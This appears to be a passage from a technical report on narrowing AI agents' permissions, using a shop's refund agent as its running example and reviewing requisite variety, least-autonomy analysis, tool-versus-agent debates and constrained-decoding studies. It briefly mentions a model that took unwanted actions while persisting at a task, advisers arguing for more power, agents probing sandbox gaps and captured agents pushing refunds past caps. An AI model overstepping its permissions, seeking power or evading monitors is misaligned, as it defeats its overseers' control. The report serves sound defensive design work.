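A shop can know exactly how broad its agent's actions are and still not know how broad they have to be. The best-known answer comes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, whose *law of requisite variety* seems at first to count against narrow effectors. Let $V(D)$ be the variety of disturbances that a system faces, $V(R)$ the variety of responses available to it and $V(E)$ the variety of outcomes that result, each as the base-2 logarithm of a number of possibilities. Then

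$$V(E) \geq V(D) - V(R).$$

To hold the outcome steady, so that $V(E) = 0$, a system needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

The law assumes that the system answers each disturbance according to a fixed rule, and that under any single response, different disturbances produce different outcomes. Each response can therefore produce a given outcome from at most one disturbance, so with $R$ responses, at most $R$ disturbances can end in that outcome. This means $D$ disturbances must produce at least $D/R$ outcomes, and taking logarithms gives the law.

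The second assumption fails because the same response to different disturbances often produces the same outcome. Suppose the shop's customers have 4,096 kinds of complaint, which is 12 bits of variety, and the shop has 8 remedies, which is 3 bits. If each remedy fully settles 512 kinds of complaint, every customer can end up satisfied. For example, a half refund works equally well for a parcel that came nine days late and one that came ten days late. Ashby's inequality would still give at least 9 bits of variety in the outcomes, or 512 different results, most of them presumably bad.

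Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* makes a similar correction by subtracting a further term for *buffering*, the variety that the surroundings absorb without any help:

$$V(E) \geq V(D) - V(R) - K.$$

In the complaints case, $K$ is 9 bits. The article's own example is a bacterium that can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

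The agent in the complaints case may have to use all 12 bits of its input to choose a 3-bit action, because any detail of a complaint could change which remedy is right. A complete rule for assigning remedies would be a table with 4,096 rows of 3 bits each, or 12,288 bits in all, and filling it in correctly might take a good knowledge of consumer law and of how parcels break. None of that requires a broader effector, because the breadth needed depends on the variety of remedies, not on the difficulty of choosing among them. For the customer who wanted a new lid, the shop needs to add only one remedy to the list and does not need to give the agent a shell.

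Counting only the remedies slightly understates the number of actions the restricted agent needs. It also has to specify an order, so 8 remedies across 200 orders require 1,600 distinct calls, or 10.6 bits. More seriously, the example works only because large groups of complaints share a remedy. If half the customers asked questions that each needed a different answer, the agent would need nearly as much variety as Ashby's law requires. A shop can check whether eight remedies are enough by listing the ones its staff used over the past year. If new remedies were still being added at the end of the year, it will need more than eight.

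### Permissions that combine across agents

A company with several agents must also account for how their narrow permissions combine. Suppose a payment goes through only if two agents both approve it. While either one withholds approval, the other has zero bits of control over the payment, but together they have one bit. Adding their separate scores would miss this. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the formula for a single agent does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

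*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) approaches the problem through permissions instead of states. Least privilege concerns what each agent can access, while Parisel's alternative, *least autonomy*, concerns what an agent's permissions allow when combined with those of every agent it can influence.

The analysis starts from a tree of the company's departments and resources. Any two actions have a *blast radius*, which measures how far apart in the company their resources lie:

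$$d(a,b) = F \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}.$$

$D$ is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and $F$ is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that reflects their sensitivity. Two actions on the same resource have a radius of zero. Parisel's worked example sets $F$ to 1.75. Two resources in the same unit of the finance department are then 0.014 apart, a finance resource and an engineering resource are 0.219 apart, and two resources on opposite sides of the company are 0.875 apart.

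One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The analysis records this link only if the blast radius between the relevant actions reaches a threshold chosen by the company's security staff. An agent's *effective autonomy* is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach through a chain of these links. A system satisfies least autonomy if each agent's effective autonomy stays within a set radius, the company has authorised every link, and no group of agents fails a test for collusion. A group fails if two of its agents can influence each other and one controls the other's access, or if a chain of influence connects parts of the company that are supposed to stay separate.

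In one of Parisel's cases, a requester agent writes evidence to a review queue, and an approver agent reads the queue and decides whether to unlock a release that the requester can then access. Each has an effective radius of 0.219, well under the example's limit of 0.5, so a review of one agent at a time would flag neither. The collusion test flags the pair because the requester can influence the agent that controls its access. The shop would create the same arrangement if it let another agent approve refunds above the daily cap based on the refund agent's summary. An attacker who had captured the refund agent would then need only a persuasive summary to get a refund above the cap approved.

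Blast radius and empowerment have different weaknesses. Empowerment counts the states an agent can reach but treats them alike, so a thousand harmless states count for more than one disastrous one. Blast radius takes sensitivity and distance into account but ignores time and the order of actions, and Parisel acknowledges that reading a resource and deleting it are at zero distance from each other. An agent that only has permission to delete the customer database and influences no other agent therefore has a radius of zero and passes the limit. Parisel intends the method to supplement ordinary permission reviews, which ought to catch that agent. The method has not been tested on a real company, and its results depend on a map of resources and thresholds that somebody has to choose and keep up to date.

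Counting bits could improve the analysis of links between agents. Parisel treats any message channel as a path for influence in both directions, whatever the channel can carry. But a refund agent is limited to 12 bits if it can send the approver only an order number, a fraction and a reason code. It can lie about the reason, but 12 bits is too few for a prompt injection, which would fit in a 500-character note.

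## The case that free reasoning with few permitted actions keeps most of the value

When the shop's agent sorted 4,096 kinds of complaint into eight remedies, nearly all the difficulty was in the sorting. Naming the remedy took only 3 bits. The case for restricting agents' actions generalises from examples like this one, and it has three premises:

1. Much of an agent's value lies in finding the right answer or choice.
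2. For many tasks, that answer or choice fits in a small typed output.
3. The trial and error needed to find it can happen inside the boundary.

If all three are true of a task, the agent's owner can take away every action except the one that delivers the result and lose almost nothing. If they are true of the tasks that account for most of an agent's value, the restricted agent keeps most of that value.

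### Oracles, tools, services and Scientist AI

Researchers made versions of this argument long before language models could call tools. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an *oracle AI*, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They thought even such an AI would be hard to control.

In the same year Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed *tool AI* in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk. According to his text, as reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool shows it to a person, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores several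 routes but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought programmers could keep calculation separate from execution in nearly all software, including very advanced AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. According to a later summary in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, he argued, among other things, that such a tool would not be trivial to build and that it was not obvious that people would or should develop advanced AI this way.

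*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as many *AI services* rather than a single powerful system. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and some develop new services. They can also produce agents, but no single agent needs wide powers. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that this picture fitted the facts quite well, although language models had developed in ways the report did not anticipate.

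Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made the most recent of these proposals, *Scientist AI*, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part of the system generates theories that explain the available data. The other estimates the probability that a candidate answer to a question is true. Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, their term for the ability to act in the world. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and leave very few affordances.

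Oracles, tools and Scientist AI all leave action to people. The refund agent acts on its own, though it can choose only from a short list of actions, and nobody has tried to remove its goals. Some objections to the older proposals therefore don't apply to it, while others apply more strongly.

### Does the value lie in the choice?

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* denies that it does. People who open Google Maps don't want good directions, Branwen argues. They want to be at their destination without having driven there. Advice is a substitute for the result, and a slow one, because someone has to read it. *Amdahl's law* shows how much this costs. If a fraction $f$ of a process becomes $k$ times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

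$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make each decision, then $f = 0.5$, and even making the program infinitely fast would only double the overall speed.

The overseer may not improve the decisions either. Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, players increasingly lost games through their own errors, including slips of the mouse.

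These are good reasons not to put a person between every decision and its effect, but the refund agent has no such person. Its runtime checks the account in a fraction of a second, and the check works as well on the millionth refund as on the first. A clerk who has approved 10,000 refunds in a row has probably stopped reading them. (The clerk might still notice a new kind of fraud that the check's programmer never thought of.)

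Drexler also expects AI to take direct control where speed matters, as in missile guidance and financial trading. For slower decisions with higher stakes, Drexler argues that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, so leaders would give up little by choosing for themselves. The chess example only partly contradicts this. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, so a weaker player has nothing to add. But when a government chooses between cheaper energy and cleaner air, the right answer depends partly on its preferences.

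The premise fails where carrying out the choice is the hard part. Branwen describes a robot arm that can grip an object only through a long sequence of finely calibrated movements. The arm's owner gains very little from knowing only which cup to pick up.

Mathematics is at the other extreme. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal general-purpose model, designed to work autonomously for very long periods, disproved the conjecture. Once the model had an argument, delivering it meant printing some text. (The model's persistence also led it to take unwanted actions, which a later section covers.)

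### How much value does a short list lose?

A choice can be hard to find and still be too varied for any short list of actions. The loss is easier to discuss with a formula. Let $A$ be a set of actions, $s$ a situation the agent might face, and $u(s,a)$ the value of taking action $a$ in that situation. The value of the set is

$$V(A) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_{a \in A} u(s,a)\right],$$

which is the average, over situations, of what the best available action achieves. An owner who cuts the agent's actions from $A$ to a shorter list $B$ keeps a fraction $V(B)/V(A)$ of the value.

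The share of value a restricted agent keeps can be much lower than the share of tasks its permitted actions cover. Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks. Its permitted actions cover 95 of them, worth \$10 each, and the other five are worth \$60 each. The agent earns \$950 out of a possible \$1,250, or 76%. At the same coverage, it would keep at least 90% of the value only if the uncovered tasks were worth about \$21 each or less.

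The calculation treats an uncovered task as a total loss, which is often too pessimistic. If the agent can pass such tasks to a member of staff for \$15 each, the shop gets \$45 from each of the five, and the total rises to \$1,175, or 94%. An action that only refers a case to a person can therefore be the most valuable one on the list. It helps less when no staff are working or when they don't know how to handle the case.

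Usage logs can mislead an owner because they usually record how often a task came up, not what it was worth. A shop that adds actions in order of frequency would leave the five \$60 tasks until last, even though an action that handled one of them would add as much value as an action that handled six ordinary tasks. Whether real workloads contain many rare, valuable tasks is an empirical question. A later section covers deployed agents that needed actions nobody had listed.

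### Why fewer actions can be better

By this formula, a restriction never helps. If $B$ is part of $A$, then $V(B) \le V(A)$, because the best action on a shorter list can't beat the best action on the longer one. Branwen calls the same argument a "trivial proof" that agents match or beat tools, because an agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever a tool does and sometimes more. Branwen adds that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

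Taking the maximum in the formula assumes that the agent picks the action that is actually best. Real agents pick the action that looks best, and a longer list gives them more chances to be wrong. Suppose the agent knows that the right remedy is worth \$10. Other actions are worth nothing, but the agent estimates their value with a random error (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of \$10). With one useless action, the agent prefers it to the right remedy 16% of the time. With ten, and independent errors, at least one looks better than the right remedy 82% of the time. An agent that knew how unreliable its estimates were would discount them and avoid this mistake, so the size of the effect depends on how well the agent judges its own errors.

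Attackers make the difference larger. When an injection succeeds, the attacker picks the action, and may pick the worst one available. If this happens on a fraction $p$ of tasks, the agent's average value is

$$W(A) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_{a \in A} u(s,a)\right] + p\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\min_{a \in A} u(s,a)\right].$$

Adding an action can improve an agent's best possible result but can also make its worst possible result worse. In the example with 100 tasks and no referrals to staff, an agent with the full set of actions averages \$12.50 per task, and one restricted to the short list averages \$9.50. Suppose the worst action on the short list is a wrongful refund that costs \$60, and the worst action with a shell costs \$5,000. If attackers control one task in 1,000 and trigger the worst available action each time, the unrestricted agent averages \$7.49 and the restricted agent \$9.43.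 The two break even when attackers control about one task in 1,650.

The result depends heavily on invented numbers. Someone who thinks injections succeed once in a million tasks should prefer the broad agent, unless its worst action costs more than about \$3 million. A loss that large is possible if the agent holds a company's credentials, and an owner usually knows less about the worst a shell could do than about the worst a refund tool could do.

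### Small outputs with large effects

Google Maps produces a small typed output, a route. Branwen points out that many drivers then follow these routes, which changes the traffic. Finding the fastest route for each driver separately can slow everyone down. No single route is dangerous, so checking outputs one at a time would reveal nothing wrong. A cap on totals, like the shop's daily limit on refunds, handles the simplest version of this problem, but a navigation company would also have to model traffic on the roads.

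Advice is a harder case, because it can lead to anything the reader is able to do. Karnofsky thought a tool would have no reason to mislead anyone, since it is instructed to calculate and display, but someone has to decide what it displays. Branwen passes on Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary might leave out the drawback that matters most to people, or present an option in the most attractive light.

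Drexler traces the danger to how developers score advice. Let $v$ be what a client gains by following a recommendation, and $q$ the probability that the client follows it. Developers who reward an adviser for results are rewarding $qv$. If an honest description of a plan worth \$100 persuades half of all clients, and an exaggerated one persuades 90%, the exaggeration raises the adviser's score from 50 to 90. Drexler would instead reward $v$, the result that would follow *if* the client acted on the advice, so exaggerating would not raise the score.

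The developer has to interpret that "if" carefully. Measuring $v$ only among clients who took the advice rewards an adviser for discouraging clients with difficult cases, because the average among the rest goes up. Drexler also expects competition to undermine the scheme. Developers who profit from demand have a reason to build advisers that people like, whether or not the advice is good.

Even an honest system that only makes predictions can change what happens. A forecast that a bank will fail may start the run that ruins it, while a forecast that it is safe may prevent one. Since either forecast could come true if published, the system would in effect be choosing the outcome. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and having a second copy judge whether releasing the answer would do harm. This removes the system's influence over the forecast,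 but the published forecast then doesn't tell depositors what will happen once they have read it, which is what they need to know.

*Tools want to become agents* raises another problem with advice. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources they own. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most capable, so the best plan may well be to give it more power. An adviser that writes free text can ask for that power and argue for it at length. A refund agent might reach the same conclusion, but it has no reason code for asking the shop for the company's credentials.

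A narrow output also gives little protection if powerful software acts on it automatically. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and having other software execute the answers. Each answer would still be only a probability, but the combined system could do whatever the other software was permitted to do.

A formal proof, by contrast, can run to thousands of lines, far more than the 12 bits of a refund call, but software can check its effects. A proof checker goes through every step and accepts or rejects the proof by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. A long proof could also carry a stolen card number in its variable names, so an owner worried about leaks would want to rewrite the names before publishing it.

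### Can the search stay inside the boundary?

Branwen's more original argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because systems learn and reason better when they can choose what to do next. Branwen sorts these choices by where they occur. The last column of the table below applies this report's definition of an external effect.

| Where the system chooses | Example | Is an external effect necessary? |
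|---|---|---|
| Within a computation | Which part of an image to examine, or when to stop computing | No, unless it consults an outside source |
| During training | Which examples to learn from next | No |
| In selecting data | Which unlabelled image to ask about | Only if the label isn't already inside |
| In designing the network | How many layers to use | No |
| In an environment | Which move to play, or how to move an arm | Not in a simulated game, but yes for a physical arm |

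Most of the gains Branwen lists come from choices that a developer could allow inside a sandbox. This is true even of AlphaGo, the Go program that is the essay's example of actions in an environment. AlphaGo reached a professional level by learning to predict moves in human games and became superhuman by playing against itself. Self-play required an enormous number of actions, but every one was a move in a simulated game whose result nobody outside depended on.

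Branwen's argument therefore supports leaving an agent's reasoning free more than it supports permitting the agent many actions. It counts most against a tool in Karnofsky's narrowest sense, one that calculates from a fixed set of data and stops. Branwen notes that records of expert behaviour contain few catastrophic mistakes, because experts avoid them, so a system trained only on such records may go badly wrong in unusual situations. The system has to explore those situations to learn what happens in them. It can do this safely in a simulator that includes them, but a simulator built from the same expert records probably won't include them.

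Karnofsky had already allowed that a tool might collect some data through a few preset safe actions, such as queries to a search service. It could list what other data it needed, and why, for a person to review. People could drop parts of that review once they had seen them work. This is close to the restricted agent, although a search query can reveal more than Karnofsky's example suggests, as the section on boundaries explained.

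Freedom to search carries its own risk. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven and more like agents. A model that is good at finding proofs may also be good at finding gaps in its sandbox. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to be safe partly because it had no goals of its own. An owner who encourages open-ended search loses some of that reassurance and has to rely more on the runtime and the sandbox.

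Program search shows how well the arrangement can work. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for the next round. Open-source successors such as OpenEvolve use the same loop. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. The evaluator can check such a result exactly, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

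AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The evaluator was a simulator based on past workloads, which could only approximate the real data centres. Google deployed the rule, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The search involved many trial programs, but the data centres had to run only the one Google chose. If the simulator had been systematically wrong, the search would have tended to find rules that exploited the error, so a trial on a few real machines would have been worthwhile.

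Drexler argues that basic AI research can work similarly, with systems that invent and test training methods without directly affecting anything else. People can set the goals and watch for problems from outside the research loop, so their supervision need not slow it down. But the results will eventually be used outside the laboratory, and limiting what a research system does during its work does little to limit what others do with those results. Drexler accepts that advanced AI services would make it easier to build dangerous agents.

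### Experiments that only the world can answer

Some searches need facts that no amount of computation can supply. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a new glue fails, to the nearest degree, and knows only that it lies within a range of 1,000 degrees. Testing at randomly chosen temperatures would take roughly 1,000 tests. An agent that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs only ten, since each result halves the range and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If the sandbox already contains a table of results, all ten lookups count as reasoning, but if it doesn't, someone has to run ten physical tests.

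Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to science in general. Their system would keep a probability for each theory and propose the experiments likely to most reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. The expected reduction is the mutual information from the previous section, here between the true theory and the experiment's result. People would then run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data.

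A yes-or-no test supplies at most one bit of information, and identifying one of 1,000 equally likely temperatures takes $\log_2 1000$, or almost ten bits. Better reasoning can eliminate wasted tests, but no agent, however intelligent, could reliably identify the temperature in fewer than ten.

This limits the third premise without refuting it. The agent needs access to an oven, but each request contains only a temperature, which a typed effector can cap at a safe value. Delay may be a bigger problem. If every test takes a month, ten tests in sequence take most of a year. To save time, a laboratory could heat 31 samples at once, spread evenly over the range, and then 31 more within the gap where the glue began to fail. That takes 62 tests but only two months. The agent can also work out this plan inside the boundary, but can carry it out only if its effector accepts batches.

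In medicine, restricting an agent's actions often loses little value because people already work under similar rules. Drexler points out that law and institutional rules usually require human oversight of experiments on living subjects and of clinical treatment. Being able to start a drug trial by itself would therefore give an agent no legitimate advantage, and most of the delay would remain, because it comes from waiting to see whether patients get better or worse.

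A typed effector is much less useful when the experiment needs equipment that nobody has built. The agent can design the equipment in the sandbox, but it can't order parts from suppliers that aren't on its list or adjust a prototype that leaks, so it has to send the design to an engineer. The design is then advice, and how much harm it could do depends on whether the engineer understands it well enough to notice something wrong.

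## What constraining a model's output format does to its reasoning

A language model reasons by writing one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it writes its requests the same way. A rule about what it may write can therefore interfere with its thinking. The case for restricting an agent's actions assumes that the agent can still think freely before it fills in a short form. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how much this interference matters.

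### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and the runtime picks a token accordingly. Under *constrained decoding*, the runtime first removes the tokens that would break a *grammar*, a set of rules for valid output, and then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. If $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the model's probability for token $x_t$ after the text $x_{<t}$, an allowed token gets the new probability

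$$p_{\text{mask}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{Z_t},$$

where $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gave to all the allowed tokens at that step. A refund agent under such a mask can't write "about half" where the form needs a number.

The mask allows a token if some valid output could still follow it, however unlikely the model is to write that output. Suppose a simplified refund request is either HALF or FULL, followed by the code LATE. The model starts with HALF 60% of the time and FULL 40% of the time. After FULL it writes LATE 90% of the time, but after HALF it writes LATE only 10% of the time and otherwise starts an explanation. The mask blocks the explanation and forces LATE after HALF, so the shop gets HALF LATE 60% of the time.

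The shop could instead let the model write freely, many times, and keep only the valid requests. This amounts to conditioning the model on a valid whole output:

$$p(x \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{x' \text{ valid}} p(x')}.$$

HALF LATE has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and FULL LATE has 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so HALF LATE now makes up only 14% of requests. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a more extreme case. A model writes five random binary digits, and the grammar accepts only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Conditioning gives 00000 a probability of 1/17, but masking gives it 1/2, because the model starts with 0 half the time and the mask then forces the other four digits to be 0.

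*GrammarRL* (2026) points out that exact conditioning requires the total probability of all valid continuations, which usually makes it impractical. It also isn't always better than masking. The mask preserves the model's judgement better if the model was only going to explain the half refund. But if the explanation was going to be "half would be fair, but this order never shipped", the mask has forced a refund that the model was about to reject.

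### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free text with structured formats such as JSON, a common notation for labelled fields, on three reasoning tasks: solving school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset, joining the last letters of several names, and tracking objects as people swap them. On GSM8K, they asked for JSON both with and without a *schema*, a list of the fields to fill in. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and their separate count of JSON outputs that software couldn't parse.

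| Model | Free text | JSON, no schema | JSON with schema | Parsing failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 | 22.8 |

Parsing failures could account for most of Claude's drop but not GPT-3.5's. Tam and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on the last-letter task in JSON mode, a setting that makes a model produce valid JSON. Every response gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not affect the answer. But on classification tasks, which are closer to choosing a refund code, JSON mode often matched or beat free text.

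In November 2024, .txt, a company that makes software for constrained decoding, published a reply, *Say What You Mean*. In it, Kurt traced one of the worst results to a prompt that told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields. The last-letter score in that case was below 10%, against about 70% for free text. Tam and colleagues had also used a second model to extract the free-text answers, which raised the free-text score. On one recorded set of these answers, a strict pattern search found 35% correct and the second model found 57%.

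Kurt reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts and a field for reasoning before the answer. Structured output beat unstructured output by 78% to 77% on arithmetic, 77% to 73% on last letters, and 44% to 41% on shuffled objects. The company has an interest in this result. The four-point lead on last letters is also only six answers out of 150. But the rerun is good evidence that the mask did not cause the 60-point loss.

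Later work has separated the effect of requesting a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it by masking tokens that would break it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing. In the six with downloadable weights, requesting a format lowered scores on the reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered them by about 1.6 more. Structured answers were usually shorter, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most.

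Three of the four commercial models lost little or nothing from the request alone. One of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did well with a JSON grammar, but its mathematics score fell 59 points when a grammar enforced XML, another format with labelled fields. With the XML grammar, it filled the answer field with statements that it would solve the problem.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompt and expected format the same and changed only the mask. Masking matched or improved accuracy across model families. On the last-letter task, a mask requiring exactly four letters raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, from 60.7% to 66.1% with the same written reasoning.

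### Reasoning first and filling in the form afterwards

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why a model needs to write intermediate text before answering. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation it can do before each token. If the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model must answer after one such computation. Assuming two classes of problem differ, as most researchers believe, it then can't solve every case of some problems, such as whether a route connects two points in an arbitrarily large network. With enough intermediate text, a suitable model can simulate any ordinary computer program step by step. The proof of the limit covers any finite list of outputs, so it would apply to the refund agent if it had to write one of its 4,000 calls immediately.

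Their method, also called CRANE, switches the mask on and off. The model writes freely until it produces an opening marker, such as a pair of angle brackets. The runtime then enforces the grammar until the closing marker, after which the model can write freely again.

Banerjee and colleagues tested nine models on arithmetic problems with variables in place of numbers. CRANE beat the better of free reasoning and constant masking by 2 to 10 percentage points. One 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 38% with CRANE and 29% with either alternative. On translating English into formal logic, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46% with CRANE, 39% with constant masking and 32% with free reasoning. Part of the gain over free reasoning came from fewer syntax errors. With CRANE, 86% of the model's formulas compiled, compared with 57% with free reasoning.

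Typed tool calls show the same pattern. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o-mini 100 hard competition problems. It solved 60% in free text but only 10% when the runtime forced it to answer with a tool call, because it filled in the arguments without first writing any reasoning. It solved 59% when it could reason in one turn and submit the answer through a tool in the next. Claude Haiku 4.5, which can write text before a tool call, scored 88% with the tool call and 87% in free text.

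Haiku lost 36 points when Fan asked it to reason inside an elaborate JSON template. Lee and colleagues found no loss in the same model, but they used simpler schemas. Half of Haiku's answers in Fan's test also hit a length limit, and quadrupling that limit raised its score from 52.5% to 84%.

Most of the penalty for constraining output format disappears when models reason privately before answering. Lee and colleagues found that turning on this reasoning significantly improved 43 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened 11. Having the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass improved 42 and worsened only 2, but it requires a second call. Fan found a gap of 5.3 points between free text and JSON for Claude Opus 4.7 on competition mathematics, which narrowed to 2.3 with extended thinking. The test had only 133 problems, so either gap could be due to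 chance.

The evidence on tool use outside mathematics is less clear. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) reports that accuracy in choosing tools rose from 69.1% to 87.5% when models named them in ordinary language. But the method also moved the choice into a separate step, so the gain may not come from the wording. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) reports that when user-facing agents had to write down their thoughts before every step, their performance didn't consistently improve.

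### Restrictions on reasoning, requests and effects

A designer who wants a narrow agent can restrict the form of its reasoning, the form of its final request, or what that request may do. These restrictions take effect at different times.

| What the designer restricts | Example for the refund agent | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the reasoning | The model must think inside fixed fields, or write no reasoning at all | While the model works out the remedy |
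| Form of the request | The request holds an order number, a fraction and a reason code | After the reasoning, while the model writes the request |
| What the request may do | The runtime rejects refunds on other people's orders | After the model has written the request |

Only a restriction on the form of the reasoning can directly harm it. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so intermediate text serves as its working memory. When Nguyen and colleagues made models begin with "Let's think step by step", scores usually rose, but one model's score on competition problems fell by 6.6 points.

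A mask on the request alone applies once that work is done. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the reasoning stays fixed and the grammar permits the right answer $y^*$, then

$$p_{\text{mask}}(y^*) = \frac{p(y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq p(y^*),$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than one. In the earlier example, HALF LATE rises from 0.06 to 0.60 and FULL LATE from 0.36 to 0.40. Both gain from outputs that the runtime could not have carried out.

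A rule about what a model's request may do doesn't change any token probabilities. If a monitor denies a refund, the model has already finished the reasoning that led it to request one, although it will see the denial on its next turn and may look for another way. Limiting an agent's authority therefore need not make it worse at working out what to do.

The separation can still fail in practice. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that describing the format in the prompt may change how the model reasons. Software can also apply a mask in the wrong place. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that models in a working agent system stopped calling tools because a mask for JSON answers also blocked the tokens that begin a tool call.

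A request form also needs a way to do nothing. If a customer only asks when the shop opens, a grammar that permits only refunds will still produce one. Adding a "none" option may not be enough for a small model. *Repair, Not Improvement*, by a different Lee (2026), tested models of up to 4 billion parameters in English and Korean. Restricting them to one line containing a tool name or "None" made them better at choosing a tool when one was needed. But in four of six combinations of model and language, they were less likely to decline when no tool was needed, by up to 29.5 points. Some of the losses occurred because the restricted models had no room to explain themselves.

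### Failures between knowing and acting

An agent can reason freely and have a simple way to act, yet still choose badly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this in a maze drawn as text on a 9 × 9 grid. The agent, built on the model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it saw the whole maze and whether it held the key, could reason at any length, and chose to move left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions.

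They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's position, key and door status from the model's internal activity. This gave an estimated belief $\hat q(s)$, a probability for each state $s$ of the maze. From the agent's choices they also inferred a value $g(s)$ for each state. With $T(s,a)$ as the state that action $a$ leads to, the *belief–action gap* is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\,[g(T(s,a'))] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\,[g(T(s,a))].$$

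This gap is the value the agent loses by taking $a$ instead of the action that looks best given its own estimated beliefs and values. The gap averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced an action before any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. Reasoning did not seem to improve the agent's knowledge of the maze. Probes identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

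These measurements are indirect. The inferred values predicted 29% of the agent's actions in unfamiliar states before reasoning and only 45% after, while guessing among the four moves would be right 25% of the time. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

Simpler observations support the same conclusion. In three cases the agent moved in a direction blocked by a wall, even though it correctly reported the wall when asked separately. In a closer study of 46 decisions, the action it favoured changed 682 times during reasoning, but the accuracy of its reports about the maze changed only 14 of those times. The narrow interface that worried Sainburg and Weinreb is unlikely to have caused the poor moves, since one word was enough to express the best move.

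The agent's preferred action typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found signs of even earlier decisions. Before a model had written any reasoning, a probe could sometimes predict whether the model would call a tool. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to change that decision, the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice.

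The refund agent might likewise write in its reasoning that shop policy allows a refund of half the price, then request a full refund. Someone who read only the reasoning would miss the mistake, but a program that compared the requested fraction with the policy would catch it, however well the agent had reasoned.

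## Expressive tools and broad permissions are different things

A payment service can compare a refund with the shop's policy whether the request came from a short form or a thousand-line program. An agent's expressiveness (how much computation fits into one request) and its authority (what its requests can change or reveal) are therefore separate design choices, and any combination is possible:

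| | Little authority | Great authority |
|---|---|---|
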